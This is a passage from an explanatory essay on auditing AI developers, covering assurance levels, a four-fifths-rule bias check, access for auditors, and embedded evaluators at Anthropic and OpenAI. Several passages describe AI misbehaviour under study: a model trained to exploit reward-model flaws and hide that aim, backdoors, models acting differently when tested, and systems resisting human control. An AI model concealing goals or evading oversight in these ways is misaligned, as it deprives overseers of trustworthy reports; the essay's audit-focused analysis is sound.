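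People get hurt by applications, but Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors can work at other stages too, and that some faults, such as badly sourced training data, are easier to deal with at the developer. A vendor that rents a model can't do much about the text the model was trained on. A fault in the model may also turn up in hundreds of products, and it would be wasteful for each product's auditor to discover it separately.

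They also distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, which are open-ended searches for what could go wrong. In 2023 there were no settled standards for language models, and a model with thousands of uses doesn't fall under any one industry's rules. They therefore proposed risk audits for the developer and the model, and compliance audits for applications, where there may be an employment or medical law to check against.

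Their scheme requires developers to cooperate. They acknowledge that outsiders without privileged access can expose harm through adversarial audits, but think auditors need the developer's help to provide assurance. *Gender Shades* fits this distinction quite well, since its auditors could show that the products failed but not why.

The three layers cover in less detail how one organisation uses a system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for assessing this. The assessor first establishes who is responsible for what at each stage, from deciding why the system is needed to monitoring it after launch. The assessor then interviews the people involved, including users and those the system affects, grades each stage against a rubric of good practice, and recommends specific improvements in a final report.

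Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents for a large private firm, and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing resources. An error rate that was fine for the first tool might be unacceptable for the second, because a wrong label may waste an employee's time, while a wrong housing decision could leave a family without a home. They report that the procedure found problems specific to each system. But they were testing their own procedure, and they say that larger and longer studies are still needed.

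### The 2026 proposal for frontier developers

The most detailed plan for auditing frontier developers is the one Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They want auditors to examine the whole company, with access to non-public information. Several contributors to the plan work for organisations that test models and could gain business from such audits. Brundage founded a non-profit, AVERI, to promote these audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the group doesn't aim to be the auditor itself, though it plans some pilot audits.

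The auditors would cover four areas of risk:

- Intentional misuse, in which someone uses the AI for a cyberattack, a weapon, fraud or sexual abuse material.
- Unintended behaviour, which ranges from an agent that permanently deletes important files to a system that resists human control.
- Information security, which includes theft of a model's weights or of customers' data, and sabotage of the model.
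- "Emergent social phenomena", meaning harm that develops between people and AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

In each area, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

Brundage and colleagues checked whether the list was complete by comparing it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. They say it covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. This is a fairly weak test, because they decided which harms were too small to count, and past incidents can't show whether they overlooked a rare disaster. They also chose to leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

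None of the four definitions mentions discrimination. If a frontier model marked down black applicants, auditors could treat that as unintended behaviour if the harm was large enough. But the proposal would not cover a state agency's benefits algorithm, because it applies only to companies that develop frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues say that high-risk uses need their own checks as well, so an ethics advocate could support the plan without thinking it sufficient.

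They want to audit companies because an auditor can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor might examine only the best-behaved of a developer's many systems, which include unfinished models, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An internal model did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face.

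The company might also change the system after the audit. Even if it kept the same model, it could loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some requests to a different model, and the test results might no longer apply.

A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm when it works as an agent and makes a long series of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

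Finally, a company with a well-protected public service might still secure its model weights poorly. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

Auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model that the auditors don't know about or lost track of its own work. Knowing who makes the decisions, and what they stand to gain, helps auditors judge how far to trust the company's documents.

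The case for auditing the whole company is strong, but the verdict could easily become vague. Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a standard way to combine all this evidence into one picture of a company's risk. Until one exists, a narrow finding about a named model may be more useful than a broad statement that a developer manages its risks well.

### What each assurance level would let an auditor conclude

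Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how safe the company is. An auditor could report with very high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What an auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | We found no sign of this dangerous ability in the time and with the access we had | The ability takes more skill to bring out; staff don't follow the written policies; the company has other systems |
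| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has had no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Someone has tampered with the monitoring or the hardware |
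| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | An entirely new way of cheating, or an unknown flaw in well-tested cryptography |

At level 1, the auditor tests several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and otherwise mostly accepts the company's claims without checking them. The conclusions soon go out of date and reveal little about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at this level.

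A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests, asks staff in several departments how they really make decisions, and checks that customers get the same model the auditor tested. These checks could show that the company had published only its most flattering results.

At level 3, auditors can examine anything in the company and review major decisions as managers make them. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors.

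Level 4 audits use methods from arms control and are designed on the assumption that the company will cheat if it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, look for altered records, and take sample chips apart to search for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety.

They recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and these dates are guesses too.

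The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3. Up to level 2, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The audits feasible soonest therefore can't be relied on to catch the deliberate deception that safety advocates worry about, but they could still prevent a lot of harm. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to catch basic security failures, and the known causes of the summer 2026 breaches included a shared password and an internet connection left open by mistake.

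### A bias check with numbers

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the employer that uses the scoring software, and the employer invites the 100 applicants with the highest scores to an interview. Of these, 60 are men and 40 are women. The vendor has claimed that its software doesn't put either sex at a disadvantage.

The auditor first works out the selection rates:

- Men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%
- Women: 40 ÷ 200 = 20%

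The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For women it is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

The auditor then needs a criterion, which in US employment practice is usually the "four-fifths rule". It comes from guidelines that the EEOC (1978), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted jointly with other federal bodies. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works against a group. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to invite 48 women for its 60 men.

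So the software fails the check. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because drawing 100 of the 400 names at random would produce a gap at least this wide only about 3% of the time. The auditor can't learn this from the ratio alone. If the employer had invited 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but a random draw would produce a gap at least that wide about 72% of the time. Under the guidelines, agencies may look at results over a longer period or from elsewhere when numbers are small. They may also object to a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

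A ratio of 0.67 doesn't show why women got lower scores, or that anyone meant to exclude them. It also doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law, because under the guidelines an employer can defend a selection procedure by validating it. The employer could show that the scores predict job performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The employer should also look for an equally valid method with less adverse impact. For example, if the software marks people down for career breaks, the employer would need evidence that these predict worse work. If the scores predicted performance just as well without that factor, the employer should drop it.

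A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that the software is fair. The software might invite equal shares of men and women but choose the men by ability and the women more or less at random, which would disadvantage the most able women. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so whoever picks the measure makes a judgement about what fairness means.

The auditor's result also depends on what goes into the calculation. The software rejected 70% of the men and 80% of the women, and dividing those rates gives 0.875, which seems much less alarming than 0.67. The stage being measured matters too. If the employer then hires 20 men and 20 women from those it interviewed, the impact ratio for the whole hiring process is 1.0. Under the guidelines, federal agencies would not usually examine the software in that case, but an auditor of the software alone would still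 report 0.67. That lower ratio reflects a real problem, because women who would have done well may never have reached an interview.

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the law on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools, but after an executive order in April 2025, the agency stopped pursuing claims based on unequal effects alone, according to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the US government, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. In October the EEOC sent the White House a rule withdrawing the parts of the guidelines that interpret the law, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection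 Procedures* (2026).

Rejected applicants could still sue after the withdrawal, because an act of Congress gives them that right. But employers would lose the guidelines' "safe harbor" for tests they had validated, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes. An auditor could still use 0.8, but with less official backing.

### A safety check on a frontier model

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. The auditor has to make this claim precise before testing it. A novice might be someone with no scientific training or someone with a biology degree. The developer also has to say how much help is "substantial", and whether the comparison is with a search engine, a textbook or other AI models.

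The word "can't" is ambiguous too. The developer may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards stop people from using it. The auditor would need different evidence for each claim.

If the developer says the model lacks a particular ability, the auditor should ask for tests run with the safeguards switched off. The auditor would check who designed the tasks, who graded the answers, how hard the testers tried to get good results, and whether the model had the tools that a real user could give it. The auditor should also rerun some of the tests, bearing in mind that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

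Some of this evidence could look much like the bias check. For example, the developer might give 100 novices a harmless planning exercise that requires some of the same skills, letting half use the model and the other half only a search engine. If nine of the 50 with the model succeeded, compared with five of the other 50, the success rates would be 18% and 10%.

The arithmetic is as easy as before, but the result is harder to interpret. With so few people, chance could explain the difference. The auditor would also have to judge whether success at a harmless exercise is good evidence of ability to do the dangerous task. And there is no long-established counterpart to the four-fifths rule for deciding whether eight percentage points is "substantial". The developer should therefore have set a threshold before running the trial, and the auditor should check that it did.

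If the developer relies on safeguards instead, the auditor needs to know how well they stop skilled people from getting past them. The auditor would ask for the results of past attempts and make new ones. The developer should also be able to show that it runs the same safeguards in every version that outsiders can use, including versions for particular customers, and that it notices and responds when someone gets past them.

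If a company's safety claim relies on safeguards, it also depends on security, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without those safeguards. The auditor would examine who can access the weights and how the company would detect a theft. Security matters less for this risk if the model has no dangerous ability.

The auditor would also want records of how the company reached its decision, including any staff objections and earlier incidents. A developer may put all of this into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. A level 1 auditor might read a summary and report that three weeks of tests had found no sign of substantial help. A level 2 auditor would verify most or all of the argument. Neither auditor could rule out that the developer had a more dangerous model elsewhere.

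### How the two checks compare

| | Bias check | Safety check |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software doesn't put women at a disadvantage | The model can't substantially help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Criterion | A selection rate at least four-fifths of the highest group's | A threshold for "substantial" help, set before the tests |
| Evidence | Counts of actual decisions, then proof that the scores predict job performance | Ability tests, attempts to defeat the safeguards, security checks, company documents |
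| Record | Selection rates by group and any validation study | Test methods and results, the versions tested, the reasons for the decision |

In both cases, the auditor compares a claim with a criterion and keeps a record so that others can check the work. Missing records can also count against the company. Under the EEOC's guidelines, if an employer has kept no data and a group is under-represented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses access without a good reason.

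But the checks differ in how much a single case can show. One rejected woman proves almost nothing about the hiring software, while one convincing demonstration that the model gives a novice substantial help is enough to refute the developer's claim.

A bias auditor measures what has already happened to a group of people, while a safety auditor estimates the chance of an event that everyone hopes will never happen. The safety auditor would learn very little about the model from a year without a biological attack, because very few people would attempt one in any year.

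Mistakes also have different consequences. If the bias auditor wrongly passes the hiring software, some people will lose jobs they deserved, but the error may show up in next year's figures, and the vendor can then fix it. If the safety auditor wrongly passes the model, the first clear evidence of the error could be an attack. An employer might reasonably keep using a score with an impact ratio of 0.79 while the vendor investigates, but releasing a model that had narrowly failed the weapons test would be much harder to justify.

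## What auditors and the public are allowed to see

An employer can give a bias auditor the selection counts in a spreadsheet. A safety auditor needs unreleased models, test records and staff who will answer questions, and the developer decides how much of this to provide. It usually also has some control over how much of the report the public can read.

### What companies publish

The public mostly depends on what developers write about themselves. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, that developers publish a short document with each model. It would include the model's intended uses, how the developer tested it, and the results for each group, for instance by sex and skin type together. If the companies in *Gender Shades* had published such cards, Buolamwini and Gebru might not have needed to test the systems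 themselves.

Frontier developers' system cards grew out of this idea. They also cover the filters and other software around the model, and some run to more than a hundred pages on topics such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. But readers see only the tests the company chose to report. They can't rerun tests that the company ran on an unreleased version of the model or with the safeguards switched off.

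The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that others can build products on. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about how each company built its model, what the model can do, and what happens to it after release. A company earns a point for each question on which it has disclosed enough.

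The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the third edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably exaggerates how much more secretive the industry became, because the researchers had changed many of the questions and added companies, such as xAI and DeepSeek, that disclosed little. Still, IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM has less to lose by disclosing than a company whose main product is a frontier model.

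The index measures whether a company disclosed something, so a high score doesn't mean that the disclosure is true or the model is safe. A developer could publish a precise but incorrect figure for its training compute, or describe most of its tests accurately and omit one with bad results.

Some evidence shouldn't be public. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard, for example, would help others do the same. Anthropic says that other facts relevant to safety, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show them to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. The public then has to trust the evaluators, so it needs to know what they were allowed to see.

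### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes the main kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights and its calculations as it processes a text, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, code, documentation, plans for its use, and the results of the company's own tests.

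| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What it doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run tests, and try to provoke bad behaviour by hand or with automated attacks | The cause of a failure, or the part of the system responsible |
| White-box | Do all of this, use the internals to guide attacks, study how the model reaches its answers, and retrain it | The developer's data, methods and decisions |
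| Outside-the-box | Trace faults to data or decisions, and design better tests | Any way to query the model |

An auditor can have white-box access to a model without knowing anything about its training data, or have every document without ever having tried the model. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

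Suppose the vendor of the application-scoring software gives an auditor black-box access. The auditor can submit thousands of applications and compare the scores, but can't try every possible one. If someone had planted a backdoor that raised the score of any applicant who used an odd phrase, the auditor would probably never type that phrase. The software might also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though the model's reasoning was still biased. If the vendor knew the test cases in advance, it could adjust the software to pass them without fixing the flaw.

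If the auditor asks the model to explain a low score, an explanation that mentions only qualifications is poor evidence that the model ignored the applicant's name. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that the explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

The safety auditor in the weapons example also can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the knowledge or has merely learned to decline. With white-box access, the auditor can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a language model's safety training. If the model shows the knowledge after such fine-tuning, it probably had it all along.

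An auditor who can read the training data might find the odd phrase that triggers a backdoor. One who can read the company's own test results can focus on areas where the company found something strange or didn't look. An auditor with only black-box access also can't tell whether a safe answer is due to the model or its filters.

The main objection to giving auditors full white-box access is that someone could copy the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers without being able to copy the model. They also discuss secure rooms and the legal duties that bind auditors in other industries. Such measures reduce the risk of theft but leave auditors dependent on the company's equipment.

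Several people at Apollo Research, which benefits if developers give outsiders more access, co-wrote the paper. Companies have an interest in limiting that access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system than direct access to its source code. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

White-box access is less useful if nobody can interpret the model's internals. Methods for doing so were immature in 2024, so an auditor might have learned more from a frank conversation with an engineer. The paper's more modest conclusion, that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, is more convincing, because readers can't interpret the result without that information.

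### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Anthropic researchers Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how much access matters. They trained a language model to have a hidden aim, then asked teams who didn't know the aim to find it.

Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave their model invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It learned the general aim of getting high scores from the reward model, and exploited even flaws it knew only from the documents. For example, it might add chocolate to a dish where it doesn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit its aim when asked.

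Four teams investigated the model. Teams 1, 2 and 3 could use its weights and search its training data, and all three found the aim. Between them, they provoked odd behaviour, looked inside the model for patterns that might reveal the aim, and searched the data. Team 4 could only send the model messages and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

This fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample, and Team 4 might have failed for some other reason. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The data may have helped more than it would in a real audit, because it contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A developer's training data may contain no such clue if an unwanted aim arises by accident.

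### Outsiders without a contract

Journalists, academics and campaigners who have no agreement with a developer are in Team 4's position, and they also face legal risks. A company's terms of service may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to make. The company could close the researcher's account halfway through a study, or sue. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in.

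In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked major developers, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, to give more protection to people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Developers would promise not to sue them for this research (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

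Companies reasonably worry that anyone who asks a model for a weapon recipe could claim to be a researcher. The proposal deals with this partly by judging conduct, such as whether the person reported the problem and avoided harming others. But a developer's promise can't stop a public prosecutor from bringing a case, so researchers would be fully protected only if the law changed as well.

Researchers who face no legal risk may still not know whom to tell about a problem. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) borrows from computer security, where there are established ways to report software flaws. It proposes a standard form for reports, so that developers can quickly understand and reproduce the problem. It also calls for developers to accept reports about any kind of flaw and legally protect the people who send them, and for a centre that passes each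 report to every company it concerns, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others.

*Gender Shades* did this on a small scale, privately warning three companies at once. The audit worked because customers could use all three products. Outsiders can't study a model this way if its developer uses it only internally, as with the one that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face, unless they are given access.

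### How evaluators got inside

Developers had begun showing internal material to outsiders before anyone discussed embedded evaluators. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided its full report, a draft of an internal team's critique, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR also gave the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report.

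METR's reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but disputed some of the reasoning. An earlier draft of their review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. Most of these issues concerned reasoning and evidence that a black-box test would not have covered.

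For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which confidential facts METR could publish.

That summer METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the conditions. From 21 July to 11 August, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several weaknesses in how the company monitored its agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators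 hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose any redactions. This serves readers badly because they can't tell whether the summary is short because the evaluators found no problems or because OpenAI removed the unfavorable findings.

### What Anthropic gave METR

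On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

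METR's team had started by 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carried a Reuters report, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of their neural networks). Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

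The exclusion of architecture is the most likely to matter for safety. Anthropic is worried about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents the six evaluators from asking most of their colleagues for a second opinion.

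UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An evaluator who finds a puzzling test result can therefore ask the person who ran the test, and may hear about another test that nobody wrote up.

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and only METR, the sole organisation in the highest tier, gets these terms. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on this basis. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's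 tier when Anthropic says that outsiders have examined something.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each with different terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo's team will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice it.

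Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It set out its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares both arrangements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people | People whom OpenAI has approved |
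| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Systems | Roughly what the company's risk teams can use, with a few exclusions | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints relevant to agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Interviews | Employees encouraged to share information | Employees whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
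| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | One report, on released models only |

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to hide data just because they make the company look bad. However, an outsider would find it hard to prove that a security reason was a pretext.

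Suppose an engineer tells Apollo in an interview that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend. According to the thread quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but probably not that the monitoring tool had been off.

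There is a reasonable case for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer in public for every casual remark. But if an incident left no records, Apollo would find it hard to prove without OpenAI's help.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Under these terms, it couldn't have told the public about most of what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. It can ask for more access as it works, and will report what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

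METR's terms at OpenAI give it more freedom within a narrower area. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's post, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities within that run and can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of how well the company monitors its models.

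As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

Goodfire is closer to a supplier. It will use its tools for analysing models' internals to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. It will share what it learns mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of it. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it would mostly be supplementation. This may well make the models safer, but it gives the public little reason to count Goodfire as an auditor.

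### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. Her criticism appears in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by NPR.

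Access to Slack matters because staff often discuss problems there before anyone writes a report. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, several people at OpenAI saw warning signs, and an evaluator who could read their messages might have connected those signs. An evaluator who has to request each document can only ask for documents they already know exist. Von Arx made a similar point about interviews: "They help you find your blind spots."

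If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A worried employee may therefore say nothing. Mother Jones objects more generally that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and can dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support most of what it says.

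OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Nobody has settled what embedding should involve, but there was a starting point, since Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Altman also didn't make his promise depend on a standard. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can request an official statement about things they learn informally.

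OpenAI presented the scheme as support for its commitments under September's White House Accord, which asks for independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". That is probably enough to satisfy the Accord. In this first phase, OpenAI has given outsiders much more access than they had a year earlier, but less than Altman, its chief executive, promised.

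A narrow scope may let a small team audit more thoroughly. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that employee-level access gives the team as much to read as an employee has, and that whatever they don't get to goes unreviewed. Apollo's six people have four months for four questions, so they might answer those in more depth than METR's six could cover a whole company. But an audit limited to narrow questions agreed with the developer won't reveal a danger that neither of them thought of.

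Neither company's evaluators can insist on staying. Before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges argued that METR is too small to check the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, and the banks can't tell them to leave.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine says researchers lost their jobs for passing confidential information to METR. The three later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge "an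 awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

Korbak knew the arrangements from the inside, but he also has a grievance against the company. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether OpenAI punished people for breaching confidentiality or for being open with evaluators. The two may be hard to separate, since a technical contact's job is to give evaluators information. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A list of approved people could help a little, because those on it would at least know they are allowed to talk.

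### What the public learned in November

METR's first major publication since its team moved into Anthropic shows that deep access can achieve a lot, though little of the evidence may reach readers. The report, published on 5 November, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz gives these figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.

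Outsiders could hardly have identified the acceleration on their own. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that it is visible only when the data include unreleased internal models. Someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published this unwelcome finding, which is some evidence that Anthropic respects the ban on vetoes.

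METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a statement that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say which of its conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration down.

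A year earlier, the redactions had been much smaller. In its 2025 review of the sabotage report, METR judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the company's stated reasons, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them reasonable and thought only a few details about differences between models mattered to its conclusions. The November subject was more sensitive because a report on what speeds up AI research is also useful to anyone trying to do so.

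METR's note also says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, which is broader than the narrowly defined categories in Anthropic's October announcement. This is most likely because the work began before the new terms did, since one of METR's staff says that it had taken several months. If so, later reports should contain more of the evidence. If they don't, the new limits on redaction will have had little effect.

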